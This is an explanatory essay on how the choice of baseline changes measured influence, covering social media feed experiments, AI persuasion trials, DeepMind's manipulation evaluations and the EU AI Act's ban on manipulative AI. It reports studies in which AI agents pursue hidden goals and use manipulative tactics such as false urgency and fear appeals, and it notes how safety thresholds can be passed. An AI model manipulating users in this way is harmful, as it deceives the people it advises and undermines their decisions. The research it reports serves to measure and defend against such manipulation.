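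"Doing nothing" can mean either that a system was never switched on or that it is running but takes no action. The difference matters little for a robot in an empty room, but a user notices when a chatbot does not answer. If Ana's chatbot had returned a blank page whenever she asked about the tax, she might have taken the silence for a refusal, grown suspicious and ended the month at 45. Against that baseline, the actual chatbot's influence is +15, not the +10 measured from natural drift. Using a bland reply such as "opinions differ" as the baseline would give another figure, and someone would have to choose the wording of that reply.

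The world also changes while a system does nothing. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) models this for AI agents in general by assuming that, at each step without an agent, the world either stays as it is or moves one step closer to its best state, because people are working to improve it. The paper calls the exact rule quite arbitrary, but it is reasonable to assume some improvement of this kind for roads or hospitals. The assumption is much harder to justify for a person's wants, which have no agreed best state and may change for the worse.

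Raters can apply the endorsement rule in *Who's in Charge?* to transcripts from a chatbot already in use without imagining what would have happened if the chatbot had said nothing. But they cannot tell from a transcript whether the user would have changed anyway.

A more practical approach is to define inaction in advance. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes a way to price AI agents' side effects, such as changes to financial records and databases or messages to third parties. A contract specifies the do-nothing action for each situation, and the operator cannot change it after seeing the price. This stops an operator from choosing whichever default makes its agent look harmless. The same rule would help with influence on people, since a company would have to decide before seeing the results whether to compare its chatbot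 with silence or with a rival product. It would not show which comparison belongs in the contract.

Carroll and colleagues concede that inaction can be hard to define in practice, and argue that designers should be even more cautious about influence when it is. In their clickbait example, the recommender must always show something, so it has no way to do nothing. They treat showing ordinary news as inaction because a site that ranks posts by users' votes would probably show it by default, but they call this choice somewhat arbitrary. Researchers who study real social media feeds also have to choose what counts as inaction.

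## Social media feeds: why switching an algorithm off is not the reverse of switching it on

Researchers and lawmakers usually treat a chronological social media feed, which shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first, as the equivalent of doing nothing. Twitter, now called X, used this kind of feed until 2016, when it introduced an algorithm that chooses and orders posts for each user. Comparing the two feeds may not be a reliable test of critics' claim that such algorithms amplify some voices over others, because users follow some accounts after the algorithm shows them those accounts. A chronological feed can therefore still contain the algorithm's influence.

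### Amplified compared with what?

*Lecture II* (2024), a philosophy lecture on how platforms distribute attention, points out that amplification "presupposes a baseline against which it can be measured". In *What Will “Amplification” Mean in Court?*, Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2022) imagine a judge who must decide whether a platform amplified a defamatory post. The judge would need to know how many people would have seen the post if the platform had worked differently, and it could have worked in several other ways.

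The chronological feed is the usual baseline, but it favours accounts that post often and does nothing to limit spam. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), an audit of Twitter, attributes the prominence of news outlets in chronological timelines to how often they post. A chronological feed also suits some platforms badly. On Facebook, someone has to decide whether it includes posts from groups, or posts that friends have commented on. On YouTube, a list of every new video would be useless. A random feed, like the one in Carroll and colleagues' simulation, gives a stranger's post the same chance of appearing as a friend's. A comparison with the platform's previous algorithm shows only the effect of the latest change.

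Stray, Thorburn and Bengani conclude in *Making Amplification Measurable* (2023) that no baseline is neutral. They propose measuring *relative algorithmic amplification*, the change in what people see under one algorithm compared with another when users' behaviour is held constant, and recommend comparing more than two algorithms. Holding behaviour constant is difficult because people learn how an algorithm works and adapt to it, which took three to six months in some experiments.

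### Twitter's chronological group

When Twitter introduced its algorithm, it kept 1 percent of users on the chronological feed. Ferenc Huszár and colleagues used this group, which included nearly two million daily active accounts, in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021). They divided the number of people a set of tweets reached in the algorithmic group by the number it reached in the chronological group, adjusting for group size. In six of the seven countries they studied, the ratio was higher for the mainstream right than for the mainstream left.

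That result depends on how the researchers combine politicians into parties. Here is an invented example with two groups of equal size, in which nobody reads more than one politician.

| Politician | Readers in the chronological group | Readers in the algorithmic group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party A's leader | 900 | 2,700 | 3 |
| Party A's backbencher | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| Party B's leader | 900 | 900 | 1 |
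| Party B's backbencher | 100 | 300 | 3 |

The average politician has a ratio of 2 in both parties. But Party A as a whole goes from 1,000 readers to 2,800, a ratio of 2.8, while Party B goes from 1,000 to 1,200, a ratio of 1.2. In the Twitter data, too, party membership did not predict how much the algorithm amplified an individual politician, although the ratios for whole parties could differ. Individual ratios are the better measure for checking whether the algorithm penalizes politicians for their party, and party totals are better for checking how much of the public each party reaches. Stray and colleagues add that the parties may simply use social media differently.

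Most researchers have no access to such a group, so they compare the same user's algorithmic and chronological feeds. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) did this with real Twitter users and found that the algorithm gave Elon Musk disproportionately more exposure. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) found 23.3 percent more right-leaning content in X's algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, and no significant difference for left-leaning content. This method rules out differences between users, but the chronological feed still depends on whom each user has come to follow. The dependence is even stronger in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026), a simulation. Its data do not show who follows whom, so it counts a user as following any account she engaged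 with in the previous period. If the algorithm showed her an account in one period and she engaged with it, that account becomes part of her chronological feed in the next.

Kristian Lum and Tomo Lazovich demonstrate the problem in *The Myth of "The Algorithm"* (2023), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They simulate 100 accounts whose interests all come from the same distribution. The program shows each user the posts closest to her interests, but boosts a few favoured accounts. Users have a 5 percent chance of following each account they see. After 50 rounds, Lum and Lazovich divide the favoured accounts' appearances in the ranked feed by their appearances in a chronological one.

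If the program has applied the same boost all along, the measured amplification is zero, however strong the boost, because the favoured accounts now fill the chronological feed as well. If the program had no bias in the past, a strong boost produces about four times as many appearances. If the past boost was strong and the present one is weak, the ratio falls below 1, so a researcher might conclude that the platform is suppressing the accounts it favours. Lum and Lazovich acknowledge that real people do not follow accounts at random. For plainly harmful posts, they suggest dropping the baseline and counting how many people saw the posts.

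### Switching on and switching off

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) found the same kind of effect in an experiment on real users. The researchers recruited active American users of X in the summer of 2023, when users could choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one. Of the 4,965 people who completed the study, 76 percent were already using the algorithmic feed, which was the default. The researchers randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. This let them measure the effect of switching the algorithm on separately from the effect of switching it off.

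The table shows participants' views at the end of the study, in percent. The first column of views gives the average score for how closely participants' policy priorities matched Republican ones, such as inflation, immigration and crime.

| Feed before | Assigned feed | Republican priorities | Trump investigations unacceptable | Anti-Zelensky sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological | Chronological | 37.8 | 19.6 | 33.4 |
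| Chronological | Algorithmic | 42.5 | 25.2 | 40.9 |
| Algorithmic | Algorithmic | 43.3 | 23.4 | 41.0 |
| Algorithmic | Chronological | 44.3 | 22.4 | 40.2 |

Before rounding, switching the algorithm on raised the three figures by 4.7, 5.5 and 7.4 points. Switching it off changed none of them by more than a point, and none of those changes was statistically significant. Neither switch had a significant effect on which party people identified with or how warmly they felt towards each party.

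The half of the experiment that switched the algorithm off had 3,759 participants, against 1,206 in the half that switched it on, so a small sample doesn't explain why switching off had no effect. The estimates for switching on are less certain. The 95 percent confidence interval for the effect on views of the Trump investigations runs from 0.8 to 10.2 points. When the researchers combined all the questions about policy and current news into one index, switching on still moved it by 0.12 of a standard deviation. Republicans and independents seem to account for the change, as Democrats' views hardly moved.

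In the second and third rows, people new to the algorithmic feed held about the same views after seven weeks as people who were already using it. This comparison is only suggestive, because the researchers did not randomly assign which feed people had before the study.

### The accounts people keep

To find out how the algorithm had this effect, Gauthier and colleagues asked participants to install a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds. The share of conservative posts was 2.9 percentage points higher in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, and the share of liberal posts was 1.0 point higher. The share of posts by political activists was 5.9 points higher, while the share by news organizations was 15.5 points lower.

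People who switched to the algorithm also began following different accounts. Among them, 11.7 percent followed conservative accounts, compared with 8.0 percent of those who stayed on the chronological feed, and conservative activists accounted for all of the increase in activist accounts. The extension also recorded what people who had switched to the algorithm would have seen if they had switched back. The share of posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds was now 9.0 percentage points higher than in the feeds of people who had never switched, a difference that did not exist before the experiment. In the other half of the study, people who switched the algorithm off kept following much the same accounts.

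Suppose Ana follows 100 accounts that all post equally often, and 10 of them support a local tax. After a year with the algorithm, she has followed 25 more accounts, 20 of which support the tax, and her algorithmic feed is 35 percent pro-tax. If a researcher then switches the algorithm off, she still follows the new accounts, so her feed becomes 24 percent pro-tax (30 accounts out of 125). The algorithm appears to account for 11 points. Without it, her feed would have stayed at 10 percent, so its full effect is 25 points.

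### Other explanations for the asymmetry

The people who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older than the others, more often white, and more likely to have a college degree and to use X for hard news. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted each group to resemble the other on such traits, and the asymmetry remained. They concede that they cannot rule out that traits they did not measure explain it. For example, someone who turns off a default may want more control over what she reads, and may react differently when she loses it.

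The new accounts may explain only part of the persistence. Switching the algorithm on raised the share of people following conservative accounts by 3.7 points, but it moved views of the Trump investigations and of Zelensky by more. People can keep an opinion after they stop hearing the arguments for it. No participant went from the chronological feed to the algorithm and back, so the experiment cannot show whether the effect persists because people changed their minds or because their feeds changed. Researchers could test this by returning a random half of the switchers to the chronological feed and tracking them for a few more months.

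The chronological users are not a clean baseline either, because some of them had probably used the algorithmic feed before the study and followed accounts they found there. The algorithm had existed for seven years by then, and the researchers asked participants only which feed they were using at the start of the study. If the chronological users' starting views already reflected some of the algorithm's influence, the 5.5 points may understate its effect on someone who had never used it.

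*Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (Science Media Centre Spain, 2026) quotes independent researchers who praised the experiment but warned against generalizing from it. Walter Quattrociocchi, a data scientist, thinks the algorithm promotes whatever gets a strong response, which happened to be conservative content in that place and period. In another country, the same algorithm might push people to the left. Celia Díaz Catalán, a sociologist, notes that X keeps changing its algorithm, so the results could be different today.

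### The 2020 Meta study again

Before the X experiment, the main evidence on feeds and political attitudes came from a 2023 study by Andrew Guess and colleagues. Working with Meta, they replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one for some Facebook and Instagram users around the 2020 American election. According to *Tu crois que c'est vrai ?* (2025), a French work that reviews such studies, these users spent less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content but less uncivil content. The researchers found no detectable effect on the users' political attitudes or polarization, and many readers concluded that algorithms matter little for politics.

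The Meta study only switched the algorithm off, and the X experiment also found no effect from doing that. Participants kept the friends, pages and accounts they had gathered while the algorithm was running. The result is therefore equally consistent with Meta's algorithm never having changed anyone's politics and with it having done so before the study began. The X experiment shows that the second can happen, but not that it happened on Facebook. Stray and colleagues point out that Facebook is less oriented around following accounts, so a mechanism that works through new follows may be weaker there. The two platforms also had different owners, and the studies took place three years apart.

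Gauthier and colleagues find some support for their reading in experiments that paid people to leave a platform, which removes the followed accounts along with the algorithm. Leaving Facebook in 2018 reduced political polarization. Leaving around the 2020 election lowered self-reported net votes for Trump, although the effect did not meet the threshold set in advance. These experiments do not show how much of the effect came from the accounts, because they also removed friends' messages, advertisements and the time spent scrolling.

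### Feeds built on Bluesky

Researchers who depend on a platform's own feeds can't be sure what they are comparing, because the company can change its algorithm during the study without telling them. William Brady and colleagues avoided this by writing their own feeds for Bluesky, a smaller network that lets outsiders do so. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes the experiment, in which the researchers randomly assigned 2,000 American users to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election. One feed was chronological, and one ranked posts by how likely the user was to engage with them. The third, the "diversified extremity" feed, started from the engagement ranking but moved political posts down if they were toxic or came from very frequent posters.

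The engagement feed contained roughly 37 percent more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election and nearly 80 percent more after it. Users of the engagement feed came to see their network as more hostile to the other party. They also underestimated how inappropriate other people found toxic posts, which the researchers checked by comparing their estimates with the average of participants' own opinions of such posts. The feeds had no significant effect on what users posted, liked or shared. After the election, users of the diversified feed enjoyed Bluesky more than users of the engagement feed did.

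*Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* was a registered report, meaning that *Nature* reviewed the plan before the researchers collected any data. The published reviews show that the baseline changed during this process. Brady and colleagues first planned to recruit people who would open new, anonymous Bluesky accounts. Reviewers objected that such users would have no friends on the network and no reputation to protect, and might log in only as often as the payment required. The researchers recruited active Bluesky users instead, which made the experiment more realistic but meant they could not observe people with no history on the platform.

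One reviewer also suggested adding a group that would keep its ordinary Bluesky feed. The researchers agreed this would be valuable but feared they could not recruit enough people, so they kept the chronological feed as the only control. The study therefore cannot show whether the engagement feed made participants' experience worse than before or the chronological feed made it better.

The reviewers also disputed the word "representative", which the researchers had first used for their third feed. A feed can represent all the posts on a platform, in which case a few very active people dominate it, or it can represent the users, which means limiting how many of those people's posts it shows. The researchers intended the second meaning and expected their chronological feed to be closer to the first. They eventually renamed the third feed.

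Finding no effect on behaviour is weak evidence that the feeds had none. Depending on the type of post, the data exclude only falls in engagement of more than about 50 to 70 percent and rises of more than about 100 to 175 percent. A one-third cut in users' engagement with outrage would have gone undetected. More people dropped out of the chronological group than out of the others, but the difference was not statistically significant, and looser rules for excluding participants led to the same conclusions.

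### Starting on the first day

People who have never used the platform would provide a cleaner baseline. A company could randomly assign them to a chronological or an algorithmic feed when they sign up, and keep them there for longer than the three to six months that users can take to adapt. It would also have to control the platform's other influences on them. Lum and Lazovich stress that account suggestions and search results affect whom users follow, so a newcomer with a chronological feed could still pick up preferences from the accounts the platform suggests.

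It is easier to start fresh with automated accounts. *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* (2025) gave bots particular interests. One of its two baselines was the videos they received before the algorithm began to favour those interests. Bots can show how quickly a feed changes, but not how it influences opinions, because they have none.

The 1 percent of users whom Twitter kept off the ranked feed from the day it appeared came closer to an unexposed baseline. But they still read posts by people who had learned what the algorithm rewards. Belén Laspra, a philosopher consulted by Science Media Centre Spain, observes that journalists and politicians also bring what happens on X into newspapers and parliamentary debates.

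Stray and colleagues suggest testing an algorithm in one country at a time, which would keep most of these contacts within the same group. But there would be few countries to compare, and any other difference between them could explain the result, as with Gary and East Chicago.

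## What the control group reads: trials of persuasion by AI

Researchers who study feeds struggle to find people whom the algorithm has not already influenced. Trials of persuasion by AI mostly avoid this problem because the conversation being studied begins only when the researchers start it. They ask every participant for an opinion, pick some at random to talk with a chatbot that argues for one side, and then ask everyone again. The others form the control group, and the difference between the two groups at the end is the chatbot's influence. The researchers set the baseline by choosing what the control group does in the meantime.

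### One chatbot, five results

Economists often report such results as a *persuasion rate*. Of the people who would not have agreed without a message, it is the share whom the message wins over. DellaVigna and Kaplan introduced it in a 2007 study of biased news media and voters, according to *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-In-Differences* (2024), and DellaVigna and Gentzkow used it in a 2010 survey to compare many studies. The formula is

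f = (y_T − y_C) / (e_T − e_C) × 1 / (1 − y_0)

Here y_T and y_C are the shares of the treated and control groups that agree, e_T and e_C are the shares that received the message, and y_0 is the share that would agree without any message.

Suppose a chatbot argues for the tax in Ana's town. Everybody in the treated group talks to it and nobody in the control group does, so e_T − e_C is 1. Afterwards, 46 percent of the treated group support the tax, compared with 40 percent of a control group that the researchers left alone. The rate is

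0.06 / 1 × 1 / (1 − 0.40) = 0.10

or 10 percent. In a second trial, the control group reads leaflets in favour of the tax, and 44 percent of them end up supporting it. If the researchers also use that 44 percent for y_0, the rate is

0.02 / 1 × 1 / (1 − 0.44) = 0.036

or about 3.6 percent, although the chatbot had the same conversations with the same results. The table adds three more invented control groups.

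| What the control group does | Control group's support | Persuasion rate | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% | 10% | The whole session with the chatbot |
| Chats with an AI about cooking | 41% | 8.5% | Discussing the tax, beyond talking to an AI |
| Reads neutral facts about the tax | 43% | 5.3% | The advocacy, beyond the information |
| Reads leaflets for the tax | 44% | 3.6% | The conversation, beyond one-sided text |
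| Talks to a human campaigner | 47% | −1.9% | The AI instead of a person |

The last rate is negative because the campaigner won over more people than the chatbot did. A share of people can't be negative, so the formula only works as intended when the control group received nothing persuasive. Strictly applied, the formula keeps y_0 at 40 percent in every row, which lowers the leaflet figure to 3.3 percent, but measuring y_0 requires a group that received no persuasion. If "the message" means any argument for the tax, the leaflet readers received it too, so e_T − e_C is zero and the rate is undefined.

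Dividing by 1 − y_0 removes what *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-In-Differences* calls "preaching to the converted". If 80 percent of the town already supported the tax, a gain of 6 points would be a rate of 30 percent, because only 20 percent were left to persuade. The same paper describes a backward rate, which is the share of eventual supporters who agree because of the message. In the first trial that is 6 out of 46, or 13 percent. Both calculations assume that the message puts nobody off. If the chatbot won over 8 people in every 100 and drove away 2, the gain would still be 6 points, but it would have persuaded 8 of the 60 who did not already agree, not 6.

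*Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* (2018) reports that the usual formula for the persuasion rate often overstates it. Outside a controlled trial, researchers may also have to guess how many people received the message. *Blameocracy* (2025) estimates how political rhetoric that assigns blame affects donations. The persuasion rate is 0.94 percent assuming the rhetoric could have reached everybody in a county, and 9.45 percent assuming it could have reached only a tenth of them. In an online trial, researchers know who talked to the chatbot, so the main remaining dispute is over the control group.

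### Cards that also take a side

Canfer Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave their control group one-sided text. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* covers nine studies of the company's Gemini 3 Pro model with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Participants gave a position between 0 and 100 on a public policy, on how to split money between two invented investment funds, or on which of two invented health supplements they preferred. About a third, the control group, then read the text on flip cards. The rest exchanged at least five rounds of messages with the model, which had been given a hidden goal of moving them towards one side. The researchers told the model to use specific manipulative tactics in half of these conversations, and in the other half gave it the goal without the tactics and told it not to deceive people or invent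 misinformation.

The cards also favoured one side. On health, for example, a participant read three favourable reviews of one supplement and three unfavourable reviews of the other. The study therefore measures what a persuasive conversation adds to persuasive reading.

Akbulut and colleagues count a belief as strengthened if someone who was neutral or already leaned towards the target side moved at least half of the remaining distance to that end of the scale. They count it as flipped if someone who leaned the other way crossed the midpoint. They report results as odds ratios, which divide the chatbot group's odds by the card group's, so 1 means no difference. Each group's odds are the number of people who changed divided by the number who did not. With the model that had only the goal, health preferences grew stronger for 300 people and did not for 300, which gives odds of 1. Among card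 readers the numbers were 315 and 231, which gives odds of 1.36. The odds ratio is 1 / 1.36, or 0.73.

| Topic and change | Cards | Model with only the goal | Model told to manipulate | Odds ratio, only the goal | Odds ratio, told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% | 1.39 | 1.46 |
| Policy, flipped | 31% | 46% | 49% | 1.83 | 2.10 |
| Finance, strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% | 3.53 | 4.76 |
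| Finance, flipped | 35% | 62% | 65% | 3.05 | 3.44 |
| Health, strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% | 0.73 | 1.04 |
| Health, flipped | 46% | 41% | 55% | 0.79 | 1.42 |

In the row with an odds ratio of 4.76, the model strengthened the beliefs of 49 percent of people and the cards strengthened those of 17 percent. That is about 2.9 times as many people, not 4.76 times as many.

On policy and finance, both versions of the model flipped and strengthened more preferences than the cards did. On health, the model told to manipulate flipped more preferences than the cards but strengthened no more of them. The model given only the goal strengthened significantly fewer than the cards. It also flipped fewer, but that difference could be due to chance.

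The researchers also invited participants to act on their opinions. People who had talked to the model were more likely than card readers to sign a policy petition, with odds ratios of 1.25 in the goal-only condition and 1.34 in the manipulation condition. They were also more likely to stake bonus money on their investment strategy (1.38 and 1.52). On health, the model had no detectable effect on what people did.

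The odds ratio of 0.73 makes the model look weak on health, but when given only the goal, it strengthened 50 percent of people's preferences on health and 42 percent on finance. Finance has the higher odds ratio because the finance cards strengthened only 17 percent of beliefs, compared with 58 percent for the health cards. If the finance cards had worked as well as the health cards, the manipulative model's odds ratio on finance would have been 0.71 instead of 4.76. This calculation is crude, since choosing a fund differs from choosing a supplement, but it shows how much the ratio depends on the cards.

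Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that stronger baselines could partly explain the differences between topics. They suggest that participants may have found the health cards, written as focus-group reviews, more appealing than analysts' views or search results. They also suggest that the model's safeguards made it less engaging on health topics, where participants rated it as more repetitive and less knowledgeable. Both explanations are probably right, but the cards can't account for the whole gap, because the model did better at flipping beliefs on finance than on health even in raw percentages.

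These studies had no untreated group. Of the people who started on the opposite side of a policy question from the model given only the goal, 46 percent crossed the midpoint, which is the model's influence measured from their starting point. Measured against the group that read the cards, it is 14 percentage points. Measured against natural drift, it would probably be close to 46 points, because few people change sides within one session for no reason, though some who start near the midpoint will.

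Participants in India differed from those in the other two countries in 22 of 24 tests, but these tests pool the conditions instead of comparing each country's chatbot users with its own card readers. Some of the difference may therefore reflect how people in each country answer surveys rather than how they respond to the model.

### What the safety threshold compares

Google DeepMind uses the same kind of comparison to decide whether a model is becoming dangerous. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a test in which 610 people either read flashcards or talked to a chatbot that was instructed to persuade them and could use manipulative tactics. The odds ratios did not come near the company's alert threshold, which is set to give warning before a model becomes seriously dangerous. The report's section on manipulation does not give the threshold's value. The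 company's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports a highest odds ratio of 3.6 for a newer model, the same as for Gemini 3 Pro and again below the threshold.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines the danger itself more broadly. A model reaches the critical level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, to the point of causing additional harm on a severe scale. A footnote defines "additional" as relative to a baseline without generative AI. That baseline includes everything propagandists and fraudsters would have done with older tools, such as telephoning their victims. Cards are a convenient but fairly arbitrary substitute for it. If they persuade less than those older tools, the test exaggerates what the model adds, which errs on the side of caution. But a model can also pass because the cards persuade unusually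 well, as the health cards did.

The framework uses a different baseline when the company decides whether to release a model that has reached the critical level. Among other things, the company considers what other publicly available models can do, since a release adds little risk if a rival already offers the same ability with fewer safeguards. As in Lukes's problem of two influences, either of which would have been enough, several companies could each release a highly manipulative model and, by this reasoning, correctly report that its own contribution was small.

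### Counting tactics

Akbulut and colleagues' second measure does not require a control group. They had another language model read the policy conversations and flag eight manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. At least one cue appeared in 30.3 percent of replies when the researchers told the model to manipulate and in 8.8 percent when they gave it only the goal. This measures how the model argues, whether or not anyone changes their mind.

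Counting cues removes the need to choose a baseline, but researchers must then decide what counts as a cue. The judging model was right on about 95 percent of clear examples, but it matched human labels on only 57 percent of a harder set full of borderline cases. On a small sample from the harder set, experts agreed with the model more often than with lay raters, but agreement was weak in both comparisons.

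A higher rate of cues did not consistently mean more persuasion. In conversations about policy, the share of replies with cues more than tripled when the model was instructed to manipulate, but the share of strengthened beliefs rose only from 55 to 56 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. Participants were less likely to change their minds in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to where it maligned some group or cast doubt on the people and institutions around them.

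These correlations do not show that fear puts people off, because the researchers didn't assign cues at random and the model may have appealed to fear when a participant was already resisting. They could test whether it does by instructing the model to use one randomly chosen cue per conversation, which would give each cue its own control group.

Other researchers count attempts instead of tactics. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, from the research organization FAR.AI, tests how often a model tries to persuade a user when asked to. Several models from 2025 nearly always tried on controversial topics and conspiracy theories. On plainly harmful topics, even the most cautious of them tried about a quarter of the time. Among newer models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 had attempt rates near zero on plainly harmful topics, while Gemini had got worse. A count of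 attempts is useful to a developer because a model that refuses to try cannot persuade anybody by that route, but it doesn't measure how many people a willing model would persuade.

### People, facts and warnings

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* also summarizes earlier trials that compared AI with other sources of persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in large experiments on political issues, and Schoenegger and colleagues (2026) found that AI models can be more persuasive than people, including political consultants and people paid for successful persuasion. A human baseline is useful for deciding whether a campaign should replace its canvassers with chatbots, but it gives little information about how much a chatbot would influence a voter whom no canvasser would have visited.

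Hackenburg and colleagues also found that a model's size and its tailoring of messages to the individual mattered less than how many facts it supplied. Lin and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in experiments with voters in the United States, Canada and Poland, where AI agents persuaded people by presenting relevant facts and evidence. If the persuasion comes mostly from facts, a control group that reads the same facts should end up close to the treated group, and the measured influence would be small. The same conversations would show a large effect when compared with a control group that reads nothing. The first comparison measures what the chatbot adds to its facts, and the second includes the effect of learning them.

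Shen and colleagues' Puppet study (2026) looked at everyday advice instead of politics. Its AI agents pursued hidden incentives while advising people and produced measurable short-term changes in belief. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) adapted the design to test a defence. All 488 participants asked for advice from an AI agent with a harmful hidden objective. Some used an interface that labelled the agent's manipulative tactics and explained the incentives behind them. Their beliefs moved 78 percent less towards the agent's objective than those of the control group, who talked to the agent without warnings.

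In this trial, the baseline is people who were manipulated without a warning. The 78 percent is how much the warnings reduced the agent's influence, and it would be the same whether the agent had moved the control group by 20 points and the warned group by 4.4, or by 2 points and 0.44. The figure also depends on how subtle the agent was. In a small pilot, the agent was so blatant that participants often saw through it on their own, and the warnings added little. The researchers then made the agent subtler, which left more for the warnings to reveal.

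Warning people that a chatbot may be manipulating them also influences them. It might make them distrust good advice as well as bad, a risk that Smith and colleagues recognize. Measuring this effect would require another group that received warnings while talking to an honest adviser.

### When the control group moves

Opinions in an untreated control group have little time to drift during a single session, but over several weeks they can move a good deal, which affects how much of the persuasion seems to last. Suppose support for the tax was 40 percent before the trial, 46 percent in the treated group just afterwards, and 44 percent in that group a month later. Compared with the starting point, four of the six points gained remain. But if the town's own campaign has meanwhile raised support in the control group to 43 percent, the gap between the groups is only one point. If a scandal has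 instead lowered support in the control group to 36 percent, the gap has grown to eight points, even though support in the treated group has fallen since the trial.

The gap between the groups can also shrink because the chatbot's arguments have reached the control group through neighbours, which would look like fading persuasion in the trial's results. Researchers who follow people for longer than the fourteen days of the experiment on moral judgments should ask people in the control group at each follow-up what they have read and whom they have talked to, including chatbots.

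## The decision a person would otherwise have made: European law on manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, bans some manipulative AI systems. A company that breaks the ban risks a fine of up to 35 million euros or 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. To enforce the ban, a regulator has to judge what users would otherwise have decided. Researchers who run a persuasion trial choose what the control group reads, but a regulator investigating a chatbot that is already on the market has no control group.

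### Four conditions

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) list four conditions, all of which must hold:

- Somebody places the AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
- The system uses a subliminal technique, meaning one that works outside a person's awareness, or a purposefully manipulative or deceptive one.
- The technique has the objective or the effect of materially distorting behaviour. It does this by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision", which leads people to a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
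- The resulting behaviour causes significant harm to that person or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The ban on manipulation in the Commission's first draft of the law covered only subliminal techniques, and the European Parliament added manipulative and deceptive ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. The ban can apply even if nobody intended the manipulation, since a system can learn such techniques from its training data. A chatbot that occasionally gets facts wrong usually falls outside the ban if its provider has warned users and built in safeguards. Significant harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic, but minor injuries such as a few bruises do not qualify.

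The Article concerns decisions, so a change in wants or beliefs matters only if it leads to a decision. If Ana's chatbot had changed her support for the tax by inventing a school closure, it would have deceived her. But the ban would apply only if her resulting behaviour was likely to cause significant harm, and one vote on a local tax probably would not.

### Which "otherwise"

The European Commission describes the counterfactual in three ways. For manipulative techniques, it is what people would have decided without those techniques. For deceptive content, it is what they would have done without any contact with the system or its content. Where the Commission contrasts manipulation with persuasion, it is what they would have decided had they been fully aware of the influences on them.

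These can give very different results. Suppose an investment app's chatbot falsely tells users that an offer ends tonight, and 30 of every 100 buy. The figures in this table are invented, and they assume that no version of the chatbot discourages anyone who would otherwise have bought.

| What changes | Buyers per 100 users | Purchases due to the influence |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot drops the false deadline | 22 | 8 |
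| Users never meet the chatbot | 12 | 18 |
| Users understand the product and the chatbot's aims | 5 | 25 |

The Article's wording fits the first row best, because the technique has to impair the decision and "thereby" cause it. Schaffer thinks courts handle a breach of duty the same way, by replacing it with lawful conduct.

The informed decision in the third row is an idealized baseline, but the Article applies it to people's ability to decide, not to their choice. One of the 30 buyers might have bought even with full knowledge and no deadline. If so, the false deadline impaired her ability to decide but did not change her decision. Another might have bought even from the honest version of the chatbot, without understanding the risks. In that case her decision was uninformed, but the deadline was not the cause. The ban therefore needs both a causal baseline and an idealized one, as Lukes's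 1974 definition of power did.

Under the Commission's idealized baseline, an informed decision requires knowing the options, their risks and benefits, and how the AI system might affect one's behaviour. Philosophers who write about ideal reflection usually require much more.

### The average consumer

The European Commission recommends interpreting "material distortion" in light of the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005. Under that directive, the law firm Lewis Silkin (2024) explains, a misleading or aggressive practice is unfair if it causes the "average consumer" to make a transactional decision, such as a purchase, that they would not otherwise have made. The average consumer is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. Hinrichs and De Hert (2025), in *Case C-646/22 Compass Banca*, trace this standard to a 1979 judgment in which the Court of Justice, the EU's highest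 court, preferred informing consumers to banning commercial practices.

An authority only has to show that a practice is likely to affect the average consumer's decision. It does not have to prove that any actual consumer, or a certain percentage of them, changed their minds. Courts use their own judgement about how the average consumer would typically react, which is not the same as the average effect in a trial. A trial of the investment app would find that the false deadline raised purchases by 8 points. But the typical user does not buy with or without the deadline, so a judge who thought only about that user might find no distortion. Another judge might think that a typical person panics at a deadline, and find distortion without any figures.

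The Court of Justice said more about the average consumer in a case about an Italian bank, Compass Banca. When customers signed a loan contract, the bank also gave them a contract for optional insurance, which included cover for risks unrelated to the loan. Italy's competition authority found that customers widely saw the two as a single offer, and in 2019 it fined the bank 4.7 million euros. The authority had wanted the bank to leave seven days between the two signatures, which the bank considered disproportionate. On appeal, Italy's Council of State asked the Court whether the average consumer was still *homo economicus*, the perfectly rational person of economic theory, or someone whose reasoning has limits.

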